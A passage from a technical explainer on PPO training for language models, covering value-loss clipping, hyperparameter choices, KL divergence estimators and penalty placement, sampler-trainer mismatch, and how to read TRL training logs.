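The same gradient steps also train the value model. Its target at each token is the old forecast plus the advantage. In the example, the old forecasts are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the targets are 1.129, 1.162 and 1.165. The basic value loss is half the squared difference between forecast and target, or 0.054, 0.034 and 0.014. The code averages these losses and multiplies the average by a coefficient, 0.1 in Huang and colleagues' runs, before adding it to the policy loss.

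Their code also clips the value loss:

$$L^V_t=\tfrac12\max\Big(\big(V_t-R_t\big)^2,\ \big(\mathrm{clip}(V_t,V^{\mathrm{old}}_t-0.2,V^{\mathrm{old}}_t+0.2)-R_t\big)^2\Big)$$

Here R_t is the target. Once the forecast before "Bring" has risen from 0.8 past 1.0, the larger of the two terms is constant and the loss no longer moves the forecast towards 1.129. This clip range is in the units of the reward score, whereas the policy's clip range is a proportion. Scores from the largest reward model had a standard deviation of about 1.9, so a change of 0.2 is small. Doubling the scale of the scores without changing the clip range halves the allowed change relative to the scores.

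After the last gradient step, the code discards all 512 responses. PPO doesn't reuse old responses because the ratios become less reliable as the policy moves away from the version that wrote them. Huang and colleagues did reuse their prompts, going through the set of about 117,000 roughly eight and a half times and generating new responses on each pass.

### Choosing the settings

A wider clip range lets the policy learn more from each batch but also lets a noisy advantage estimate do more harm. The usual value of 0.2 comes from PPO's earlier use in games and robotics, and it may rarely matter for language models. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and that turning it off, along with clipping in the value loss, didn't lower the reward.

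Clipping treats rare and common tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 could rise to 1 without reaching it. The symmetrical clip therefore slows learning when a policy needs to learn a word or reasoning step that it almost never produces. DAPO, a 2025 system for training reasoning models, raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8.

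Clipping can take effect only when PPO takes more than one gradient step per batch. With one step, every ratio is 1 when the code computes the gradient, and PPO reduces to an ordinary policy gradient with a value model. Taking more steps gets more learning from each batch of text, which is slow and expensive to generate, but the later steps use data from an older policy. Lambert reports that many language-model runs take one step, while DAPO takes 16. Tülu 3, an open family of chat models, was trained with four passes over each batch at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, but this was cut to one at 405 billion to keep training stable.

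The learning rate sets the size of each step. Too high a rate can push ratios far outside the clip range in one step, and too low a rate wastes generated text. Huang and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO at all three model sizes, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had tuned each stage separately. A single rate makes the work easier to reproduce but may not be the best for any one model. Ahmadian and colleagues tried 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ for PPO and chose 10⁻⁶.

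Huang and colleagues argue that starting the value model as a copy of the reward model improves the first gradients the policy receives and limits drift. But in their own printout, the reward model's outputs before the end-of-text token were almost always negative. On one summary, it gave −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the last. A value model that starts from those weights predicts values that are far too low through most of a response, so nearly every early token appears better than expected. Whitening removes the part of this error that all tokens share, but not the part that depends on a token's position.

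Value pre-training deals with the problem more directly. The developer samples responses from the starting policy, trains only the value model on them until its forecasts settle, and then begins to update the policy. This requires some extra generation at the start. It also delays any visible gain in reward, which may be why developers skip it in many short runs. Value pre-training is most worthwhile when responses are long, because the advantages of early tokens then depend heavily on the forecasts.

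Developers can also mix ordinary pretraining text into the updates, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. They found that this reversed PPO's losses on public benchmarks better than a larger KL penalty did. A larger penalty restrains the policy everywhere, even where the reward model is right, whereas pretraining text protects general abilities more selectively. Mixing in this text requires more computation per step, another coefficient to tune and suitable pretraining data. It may be unnecessary for a team that only wants better summaries.

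### Implementation details that change results

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Huang and colleagues turn it off in all three stages because it makes the same token's log-probability vary each time it is computed. If this variation alone raises a log-probability by 0.2, the ratio is 1.22 and the token is already outside the clip range before the policy has learned anything. The same noise also affects the KL penalty.

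During supervised fine-tuning, training code pads short responses to a common length and excludes the padding tokens from the loss. Many developers use the end-of-text token as padding, so the code also excludes the real end of the response, and the model never learns to stop. PPO then starts from a policy that often runs to the length limit. Huang and colleagues use a separate padding token, and their final models learned to end their summaries.

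The code also has to combine the losses of many tokens into one number. It can average within each response first, which gives every response equal weight, or average over all tokens in the batch, which gives every token equal weight. Lambert compares a four-token answer with a seven-token one. Under the first method, each token has a gradient of 0.25 in the short answer and 0.14 in the long one, while under the second, every token has 0.18. Averaging by response therefore weakens the penalty on each token of a long, bad answer, which can make a policy wordier for reasons unrelated to the reward model.

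Unlike the original PPO code, large training systems often generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. The two programs can give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical weights, so if the code takes π_old from the generating program, the ratios don't start at 1. Careful implementations recompute the old log-probabilities with the training program, then correct for the remaining mismatch with a separate weight, capped so that no single token can dominate the update.

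### Whether the value model earns its cost

The value model takes up memory that may be scarce. Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on machines with eight H100 processors, and for the 6.9-billion-parameter models they had to move the reward and reference models out of the processors' memory to make room. But the value model gives each token its own advantage, and the developer needs to sample only one response per prompt. Whether it is worth the memory depends on how accurate its forecasts are, and Lambert notes that researchers haven't established best practices for training such a model from a language model.

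Ahmadian and colleagues tested this in 2024 by removing parts of PPO. They trained Pythia-6.9B on the Reddit summarisation task and on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, and Llama-7B on the dialogues. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the summaries or preferred answers already in the datasets. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer.

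| Method | What each reward is compared with | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | value model, with GAE and clipping | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | value model, with λ at 1 and no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | moving average of past rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO | average of three other answers to the prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

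REINFORCE, a method from 1992, and RLOO both treat the whole response as a single action. RLOO beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points, and the paper concludes that PPO is unnecessarily complicated for RLHF. Training on games often starts from a random policy, whose updates are noisy, while RLHF starts from a model that can already write roughly suitable responses. After the first token, the paper's Llama model put about 60% of its probability on the single likeliest token and more than 90% on the top 16. With so little noise to remove, using a value model to reduce it isn't worth the bias it adds.

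The intermediate rows show that the value model wasn't the main reason PPO scored lower. Replacing it with a moving average, which takes almost no compute, raised the win rate by only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points, so the value model didn't help in these runs but did little harm. On the Llama dialogues, the vanilla policy gradient closed 20 of the 32 points between PPO and RLOO while still using a learned value baseline. Much of the remaining gain came from RLOO's extra samples per prompt.

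There are also signs that this PPO baseline was weak. Its answers to the Llama dialogues averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, and a judge asked which answer is more helpful will rarely choose such a short one. On the summaries, Huang and colleagues' best PPO model, also built on Pythia-6.9B, beat the human-written references in nearly 80% of comparisons. Their judge was GPT-3.5, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 67.6% for PPO and 77.9% for RLOO, which were judged by GPT-4. Still, it suggests that a well-tuned PPO run can do about as well as RLOO on this task. The researchers who compared the two methods tried fewer learning rates for PPO than for RLOO, but this probably made little difference because both ended up with the same one.

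Ahmadian and colleagues reported win rates at the point of highest test reward and didn't study overoptimization, so we can't tell from their results which method keeps improving human preference for longer as the reward score rises.

By 2025, the debate had moved to reasoning models, whose answers can run to tens of thousands of tokens. GRPO, the popular choice for such models, divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group, which can magnify noise when the scores come from a reward model. Four answers that score 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 receive the same advantages as four that score −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the best answer in each group gets 1.34. Yet a gap of 0.01 between two scores predicts a preference of only 50.25% to 49.75%. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, drops the division, which makes its advantages the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor.

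Other critic-free methods, which have no value model, change how PPO uses the ratio. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) calculates one ratio for the whole response because the reward is also for the whole response. CISPO, from the developer MiniMax, caps the ratio and uses it as a weight, but never removes a token's gradient. With a cap of 2, the probability of "water" would keep rising at a ratio of 1.3. Lambert says much recent work on these algorithms addresses the mismatch between the programs that generate text and the programs that train the model, especially for very large models.

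There is also evidence in favour of the value model. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) attribute PPO's failures on long chains of reasoning to the way developers train the value model. The value model starts with biased forecasts, and at λ = 0.95 a surprise at the end of a 1,000-token answer reaches the first token multiplied by 0.95⁹⁹⁹, which is effectively zero. They pre-train the value model and use a different λ for its targets than for the policy's advantages. *VAPO* (2025) combines these repairs with several other changes. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it reports a score more than ten points above the published result of DAPO, which has no value model.

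That is a large margin, but it came from a package of changes, so the value model's own contribution is unknown. A program also checked the final answers, so neither method had a learned reward model to exploit. For short responses scored by a reward model, the evidence from 2024 gives little reason to use a value model. For long ones, a well-trained value model may justify the memory it takes, because a single advantage applied to thousands of tokens gives very little information about which of them helped.

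A developer who already has PPO running can check whether the value model is helping, with almost no extra work, by comparing its predictions with the rewards that followed. If the predictions are no closer to those rewards than the batch average is, the value model is using memory without improving the advantages.

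## Measuring how far the policy has moved

PPO training logs usually contain two KL divergences. One measures step-to-step drift by comparing the policy with the version of itself that generated the current batch, and it returns to zero with every new batch. The other compares the policy with the reference model and accumulates over the whole run.

Training logs record step-to-step drift using the probability ratio of each token, an approximate KL divergence averaged over the batch, and the clip fraction, which is the share of tokens whose ratio is outside the clip range. When these values are high, the policy is learning from responses it would no longer write, so the advantages become unreliable. The reward model's scores may also be unreliable if the policy has drifted far from the reference model, because it now writes text unlike the responses people compared to train the reward model.

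Small policy updates can add up to a large change. Take the earlier reference model, which gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and suppose each batch raises the policy's log-odds of "yes", ln[p/(1 − p)], by 0.1.

| Batches so far | Probability of "yes" | KL from the previous version | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.0012 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.0010 | 0.111 |
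| 20 | 0.881 | 0.0005 | 0.328 |
| 40 | 0.982 | 0.0001 | 0.603 |

Every ratio in this series lies between 0.90 and 1.05, so the clip fraction is always zero. But the probability of "no" has fallen from 50% to under 2%, and the KL divergence between successive policies shrank while the divergence from the starting policy grew. If all fifty tokens of a response shifted this much, the response's divergence from the starting policy would be 0.06 nats after the first batch and 30 nats after forty.

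Adding up the forty step-to-step figures gives only 0.024 nats, one twenty-fifth of the true total. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so ten equal steps in one direction produce nearly a hundred times the divergence of one step. Steps in opposite directions can cancel and leave almost no total drift. A developer can't calculate either measure from the other and therefore needs to log both.

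### Estimating KL from sampled text

An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every response the policy could write. At a single position the sum is feasible (GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens), but the code would need both models' full distributions. PPO code normally keeps just the log-probability of the token that the policy sampled. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators that need nothing more. With w as the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's, they are

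$$k_1=-\ln w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln w)^2,\qquad k_3=(w-1)-\ln w$$

If a token has a log-probability of −1.0 under the policy and −1.5 under the reference, then ln w is −0.5 and w is about 0.607, so k1 is 0.5, k2 is 0.125 and k3 is about 0.107. KL divergence is an average over all the tokens the policy might have sampled, so there is no correct value for a single token. The estimators differ in whether their values average to the true KL divergence and in how widely those values vary around it.

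If there are only two possible tokens, and the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 while the reference model gives it 0.5, the true KL divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.193 nats.

| Estimator | Value when the policy samples "yes" | Value when it samples "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |

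The k1 value is negative whenever the policy samples a token that the reference model considered more likely. The average is still positive because the policy samples such tokens less often. In a small batch, chance can make the average negative. For example, three samples of "yes" and two of "no" give an average k1 of −0.085. A slightly negative average k1 early in training, when the true divergence is close to zero, is therefore ordinary noise.

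Schulman measured the noise with pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value would take 40,000 independent samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. At a true divergence of 0.5, the standard deviations were much closer, at 2 times the true value for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, while k2 was 25% too high on average. So k3 helps most with small divergences, such as those between one policy version and the next.

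The advantage of k3 is less certain for language models, whose token probabilities range over many orders of magnitude. If the policy samples a token to which it gave a probability of 0.001 and the reference gave 0.5, k1 is −6.2 and k3 is 493. One such token can dominate a batch's average. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which replaces part of the random sampling with an exact average over every possible next token at each position. The code therefore needs the full next-token distributions, which the simpler estimators don't require.

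These estimates assume that the policy being scored generated the tokens. PyTorch's documentation for *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, the result is still non-negative but no longer estimates either KL divergence. This makes k3 poor at revealing sampling errors, such as generating text at one temperature and scoring it at another. A k1 average that stays clearly negative over many batches points to such an error, because a true KL divergence can't be negative, but the k3 average from the same tokens would look normal.

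### Per-token averages and per-response sums

The KL divergence between policies over whole responses is the expected sum of the token-level divergences along the response (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*). Some logs show this sum and others show an average per token.

A ten-token response that has drifted by 0.5 nats per token has a higher average drift than a hundred-token response that has drifted by 0.1, but a lower sum, 5 nats against 10. If the policy learns to write answers twice as long at the same drift per token, the sum doubles and the average stays the same. PPO's penalty is based on the sum, so a longer answer normally receives a larger penalty under the same β.

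A per-token average can also hide where the change happened. If one token contributes 5 nats and 49 others contribute nothing, the average is 0.1 nats, the same as if all fifty had contributed 0.1 each. Comparisons between papers also need care because response lengths differ. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats on 24-token continuations, or 0.33 nats per token. Over a 500-token answer, 8 nats would be 0.016 per token.

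### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Ouyang and colleagues' version of PPO subtracts the KL estimate from the reward. GRPO popularized adding the estimate to the loss instead, where the training software differentiates it along with the rest of the loss. The two methods produce different gradients, even though they look interchangeable.

A change in the policy's weights affects the KL divergence in two ways. It alters the log-probabilities of the responses already sampled and which responses the policy will sample in future. A penalty in the loss captures only the first effect, while a penalty in the reward works through the second by making heavily penalised responses less likely. With k1, the first effect averages to zero, so k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient by itself. Tang and Munos show that k1 in the loss adds noise to the gradient without restraining the policy. In a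 small test problem, the divergence grew when they tried to reduce it this way.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested four arrangements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using RLOO and a program that checked the answers. The table lists their results alongside the gradients in the two-token case, with the policy at 0.8. The correct gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the log-odds of "yes" is 0.222. It is positive, so training should make "yes" less likely.

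| Arrangement | Gradient in the two-token case | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.222 | stable, with the best final scores |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | −0.078 | partial or complete collapse at every β tested |
| k3 in the loss | 0.300 | stable, with lower final scores |

Although k3 estimates the divergence with lower variance, putting it in the reward gives the gradient the wrong sign. The penalty is 0.584 for "no" and only 0.095 for "yes", so it discourages the token that the policy already makes too unlikely and pushes the policy further from the reference.

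Putting k3 in the loss, as GRPO popularised, restrains the policy, but its gradient follows KL(π_ref‖π) rather than the intended KL(π‖π_ref), which changes the policy that training aims for. Suppose the reference model outputs "yes" and "no" equally often, and "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores 0. At β = 1, the two optima are nearly the same, with "yes" at 73% under the intended divergence and 71% under the swapped one. At β = 0.1, the intended optimum outputs "yes" more than 99.99% of the time, and the swapped one 95%. The swapped divergence heavily penalises giving very low probability to anything the reference model would write, so some probability stays on "no" however small its reward.

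Shah and colleagues got their best results by putting k1 in the reward. For Qwen at β = 0.05, this scored on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests than putting k3 in the loss, and 19% higher on college science questions outside the training data. For Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (16%) than on science (4%). They did not test PPO with a learned reward model, where a good restraint matters more.

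Tang and Munos also point out that when the penalty is in the loss, even a correct gradient for each token ignores that token's effect on later tokens. If an unusual opening word leads the policy into fifty words that the reference model would seldom write, a token-level loss doesn't penalise the opening word for them. In PPO, the later penalties are part of the future reward, so they do count against the opening word. Tang and Munos also show that k2, whose average is biased, gives the correct single-token gradient when placed in the loss. A good estimator for monitoring can therefore differ from a good one for training, and a developer can log k3 while penalising k1.

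### A fixed β or a target

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the policies hard to compare. In some experiments they chose a target divergence and let the code adjust β after each batch:

$$u=\frac{D}{D^{*}}-1,\qquad \beta_{\text{new}}=\beta\,\Big(1+K\,\min\big(0.2,\ \max(-0.2,\ u)\big)\Big)$$

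Here D is the current drift from the reference, D* is the target, u is the relative error, and K, set to 0.1, controls how fast β responds. With a target of 8 nats and a current value of 12, the relative error is 0.5. Clipping reduces it to 0.2, so a β of 0.05 becomes 0.051. At 8.8 nats, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. Because no batch can change β by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 batches. A policy that drifts suddenly can therefore move far past the target before β rises enough to restrain it.

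The controller compensates for the scale of the reward model. If all the scores doubled, it would raise β until the drift returned to its target. But it also makes the KL divergence less useful as a diagnostic. With a fixed β, a growing divergence shows that the policy is still gaining enough reward to outweigh the KL penalty. With a controller, the divergence settles near the target, so that information appears in the changes to β instead. The controller can also cause drift that would not otherwise occur. If the policy stops at 5 nats, below the target, because there is nothing more to gain, the controller lowers β until the policy moves again.

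In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert writes that practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β, or to none. Hugging Face removed the adaptive controller class from TRL in a rewrite. A fixed β is simpler and depends less on a noisy estimate, but β alone gives little information about how far the policy moved. Developers can also report the final divergence and response length without extra work.

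### Training without a penalty

DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two open systems from 2025, train reasoning models with rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. The original reason for keeping the policy near the reference was to stop it from exploiting a learned reward model, which these systems don't use. Long chains of reasoning may also need to differ considerably from the starting model's outputs. Dropping the penalty also saves memory, because the training system no longer has to keep a reference model loaded.

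According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. He and his co-authors tested this choice in TMax, a recipe for training agents to work in a terminal. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on no penalty (β = 0). Lambert also shows a run of OLMo-2-7B without a penalty. The checked reward climbed over about a million episodes, while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he calls healthy.

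An experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, April 2026) appears to contradict all this. Kaddour trained small transformers to manipulate short token sequences, such as by reversing them, and rewarded the models only if the entire output was right. GRPO with a KL penalty failed on 14.5% of seven-token sequences and 27.6% of eight-token ones. Without the penalty, the failure rates were 66.6% and 92.5%, the model learned nothing useful on longer sequences, and error rose during training.

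This penalty was tied to the policy that generated the batch, because models trained from scratch had no separate reference. It limited drift over several gradient steps on the same responses, so removing it is different from removing a penalty for drift from a reference model. When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and only the penalty affects the update. Excluding these groups raised GRPO's error from 6.3% to 29.7%, apparently because they had been pulling the policy back towards the one that generated the batch. But PPO, which relied on clipping, failed on 12.0% of the seven-token sequences and 26.3% of the eight-token ones, slightly less often than GRPO with its penalty. The penalty may therefore have been essential only to this version of GRPO.

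Neither result settles the question for a learned reward. Rule-based rewards remove the error that the penalty guards against, and Kaddour's experiment concerned the other kind of drift. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) provide more relevant evidence in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They optimised a learned reward without an explicit KL penalty, but changed the reward to allow for errors in the reward model, using the divergence only to set the size of that allowance. Their method's gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. The gold reward came from a model rather than from people, and its peak shows little about how a run behaves afterwards. The result still suggests that a drift penalty is one of several possible protections, though it doesn't support removing the penalty without replacing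 it.

### When sampling and training software disagree

The program that generates text and the one that computes gradients may round numbers differently or carry out operations in a different order, so they can give the same token different probabilities even with the same weights. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which ones process it.

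Suppose the sampling software gave "water" a probability of 0.20 and the training software gives it 0.23. If the code divides by the sampler's figure, the token has a ratio of 1.15 before any learning, and a 5% rise in its probability takes the ratio past the clip limit of 1.2. Small gaps also add up over long responses. A consistent difference of 0.001 in log-probability per token comes to 10 nats over 10,000 tokens, which would make a correction weight for the whole response about 22,000.

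Delay adds to the mismatch, because an asynchronous system keeps all its processors busy by generating text with older weights while the trainer updates the policy. Lambert writes that in agents with more than twenty turns of tool use, drift from the sampling policy has replaced drift from the starting model as the main cause of failure. In TMax, training was stable below five assistant turns and became less stable past ten. The TMax result comes from a single recipe, and longer tasks also differ from short ones in other ways.

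Shah and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty helps when the training data is stale. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on number puzzles at three levels of delay, with a β of 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty, with the estimator k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. They add that regularly replacing the reference model with a recent policy can close the gap between runs with a penalty and runs without one. A penalty tied to the original model may therefore have helped mainly by slowing changes to the policy.

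The more direct remedies act on individual tokens. Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, up to a cap. With a cap of 2, "water" gets a weight of 1.15, while a token ten times as likely under the trainer as under the sampler gets 2 instead of 10. IcePop, as Kaddour describes it, drops a token's gradient when this ratio falls outside a chosen window. Truncation introduces bias but keeps some signal from badly mismatched tokens, which IcePop discards. Lambert reports that GLM-5 uses IcePop and that Kimi's developers use a similar window.

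A developer can detect a mismatch before it does damage by comparing log-probabilities on a fresh batch, before the first gradient step. The sampling and training programs should give every sampled token nearly the same log-probability. Any gap comes from the software or from stale weights, because PPO hasn't yet updated the policy on that batch.

### Whether the ratio is a good measure of change

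Clipping uses a token's probability ratio to measure how far the policy has moved. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that clipping restrains rare tokens too much and common ones too little. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) illustrates this with two changes. A token that rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, far outside the clip range, although less than a thousandth of the total probability has moved. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, which a lower limit of 0.8 permits, although 19% of the total probability has moved to other tokens. If all other tokens are grouped together, the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old is about 120 times as large for the second change as for the first.

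Qi and colleagues' method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), limits the absolute change in a sampled token's probability. With a limit of 0.1, the rare token could continue to rise and the common one would stop at 0.89. DPPO blocks an update only when it would move the policy further beyond the limit. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (January 2026) shows that for small policy changes, the variance of the ratio approximates a symmetric variant of KL divergence, and proposes limiting that variance instead of clipping each token's ratio.

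*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) points out that DPPO still uses only the sampled token to determine whether an update moves the policy further from the one that generated the batch. Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 when the batch was generated, and now have 0.31, 0.60 and 0.09. An update that favours the first token would move it further from 0.30. But most of the probability it gains would come from the second token, which is now far above its old value, so the distribution as a whole would move closer to the old one. The paper proposes calculating whether an update would increase the divergence, and blocking it only if it would.

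The argument about rare and common tokens is mathematically correct, but how much it matters in practice depends on how often clipping takes effect. In Ahmadian and colleagues' RLHF runs, switching clipping off did no harm, so a better clipping rule could have improved little. Long reasoning runs with stale or mismatched samples contain far more extreme ratios, so the new methods can help more there.

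### What the divergence leaves out

KL divergence measures changes in probability, regardless of how much they affect meaning. If the reference model opens its answers with "Certainly" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time, and the policy reverses these figures, the divergence at the first word is 4.5 nats, but the change makes no difference to readers. If the policy lowers the probability of "not" from 0.6 to 0.4 in a sentence about whether two medicines are safe together, the divergence at that word is only 0.08 nats, but the more likely answer is now the opposite one.

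Averaging over prompts also hides large changes on rare prompts. Suppose the policy goes from refusing a dangerous request 99% of the time to complying 99% of the time, and such requests make up one prompt in a thousand. The KL divergence of 4.5 nats on those prompts adds only 0.0045 nats to the average, too little to distinguish from noise. If the training prompts contain no such requests, the change adds nothing to the average.

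The usual estimate also poorly detects what the policy has stopped writing, because its samples come from the policy. In the two-token series, the divergence from the reference was 0.603 nats after forty batches and cannot exceed 0.693, even if "no" disappears. The divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref‖π), is 1.3 nats at that point and has no upper limit. To look for lost variety, a developer can sample answers from the reference model and check what probability the policy still assigns them.

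KL divergence can still predict some kinds of damage. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the model forgot of its earlier abilities. This is a reason to watch drift even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Distance from the original model naturally tracks forgetting, because forgetting is the loss of what that model could do. But two policies that are both 10 nats from the reference can differ completely in whether people prefer their answers, because that depends on how each policy changed. Reading the sentences around the tokens with the largest log-ratios shows what changed, such as the policy's greetings or its advice.

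## Reading the training curves

A PPO log shows reward, drift and a dozen or so other metrics, whose names vary between libraries. The names below come from TRL, and Hugging Face defines them in its PPO trainer documentation.

| TRL's name | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `objective/scores` | mean reward score | whether people agree with the reward model |
| `objective/non_score_reward` | mean KL penalty per response | whether the drift was worth its cost |
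| `objective/rlhf_reward` | mean penalised reward | whether a change came from the score, the drift or β |
| `objective/kl` | drift from the reference | whether the drift improved the answers |
| `objective/entropy` | negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, summed over each response | whether a change came from confidence or length |
| `policy/entropy_avg` | spread of the next-token probabilities during the gradient steps | whether any lost variety mattered |
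| `policy/approxkl_avg` | step-to-step drift | drift over the whole run |
| `val/ratio` | mean probability ratio | how far single tokens have moved |
| `policy/clipfrac_avg` | share of policy updates that PPO clips | how far past the limit they went |
| `loss/policy_avg` | mean policy loss | whether the answers are improving |
| `loss/value_avg` | error in the value model's forecasts | whether the error is large for these rewards |
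| `val/num_eos_tokens` | number of end-of-text tokens | whether the finished answers are good |

The documentation defines the penalty as β times the KL divergence, a positive number, and subtracts it from the score. A program can instead store the penalty as a negative number and add it. The total is the same, but someone who assumes the wrong sign will mistake a growing penalty for a growing bonus.

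One row of the log is enough to check the sign of `objective/non_score_reward` and whether `objective/kl` is a sum over the response or an average per token. Suppose, for illustration, that the score is 2.0, β is 0.05 and the penalised reward is 1.5. The deduction is 0.5, so if `objective/non_score_reward` is −0.5, the code uses the opposite sign to the documentation. A deduction of 0.5 at this β requires a summed divergence of 10 nats, so `objective/kl` should be 10 if it is a sum, or 10 divided by the number of tokens if it is an average. A row from the middle of the run is best, because the KL estimate is close to zero at the start and noise can make it negative.

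### When the two reward curves disagree

The raw score and the penalised reward can move in opposite directions, even though both come from the same responses. This example uses invented numbers and sets β to 0.05.

| | Early in the run | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| KL from the reference, in nats | 10 | 40 |
| KL penalty | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Penalised reward | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The extra 30 nats added 1.5 points to the penalty, but the score rose by only 1.0. With a β of 0.02, the same two policies would have had penalised rewards of 1.8 and 2.2, and the curve would have risen. The curve's direction therefore depends partly on the developer's choice of β.

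PPO is meant to maximise the penalised reward, so a long fall at a fixed β means that the optimisation is failing. The learning rate may be too high, or the advantages too noisy. The fall doesn't show that people would like the later answers less. The reward model scores those answers higher and so predicts that people would prefer them. A gap of 1.0 between two answers corresponds to a 73% preference for the higher-scoring one.

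If a controller adjusts β, the penalised reward can also fall without any change in the policy. At a score of 3.0 and a divergence of 10 nats, doubling β from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the penalised reward from 2.5 to 2.0. Plotting β on the same chart helps identify these drops.

Hugging Face calls the penalised reward the ultimate objective of RLHF training and advises that it "should keep going up" if training works as intended. This is a sound check on the optimiser but a much weaker check on the quality of the answers, because the penalised reward includes any error in the reward model.

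The documentation's evidence for its trainer is the summarisation test mentioned earlier, which started from Huang and colleagues' supervised and reward models and ran for a million episodes, with a deduction of 1.0 for unfinished summaries. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the trained policy won 64.7% of its comparisons and the supervised model won 33.0%. These figures don't add up to 100%, so they probably come from separate comparisons with the same summaries, most likely the human-written ones. Even allowing for the biases of model judges, this is good evidence that the run produced a better summariser. But the test compares only the start and end of the run, so it doesn't show whether the policy was better halfway through.

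### Ratios, clipping and losses

Hugging Face recommends keeping `val/ratio` around 1.0, and treats values such as 2.0, 1000 or 0.1 as a sign that the updates are too drastic. A mean far from 1 does deserve attention, but a mean close to 1 is weak reassurance. Over many tokens sampled from the old policy, the expected ratio is exactly 1 however far the new policy has moved:

$$\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a)}=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)=1$$

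Suppose the old policy gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each and the new one gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, both far outside the usual clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, but their mean is 1.0, so the change shows up in the clip fraction and not in the mean ratio. TRL also logs `val/ratio_var`, which it describes as the variance of `val/ratio`. This value can stay near zero despite the change if the code averages the ratios within each small batch before taking the variance.

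These figures are uninformative when PPO takes one gradient step per batch, because every ratio is then 1 by construction. The starter command in TRL's documentation does this, with one pass and one mini-batch. In such a run, a ratio other than 1 indicates a fault, such as active dropout or a mismatch between the sampling and training programs.

The policy loss is even less useful, although Hugging Face describes it as "indicating how well the policy is performing". Most PPO code whitens the advantages to average zero, so at the first gradient step, when every ratio is 1, the loss is about zero whether the policy is good or bad.

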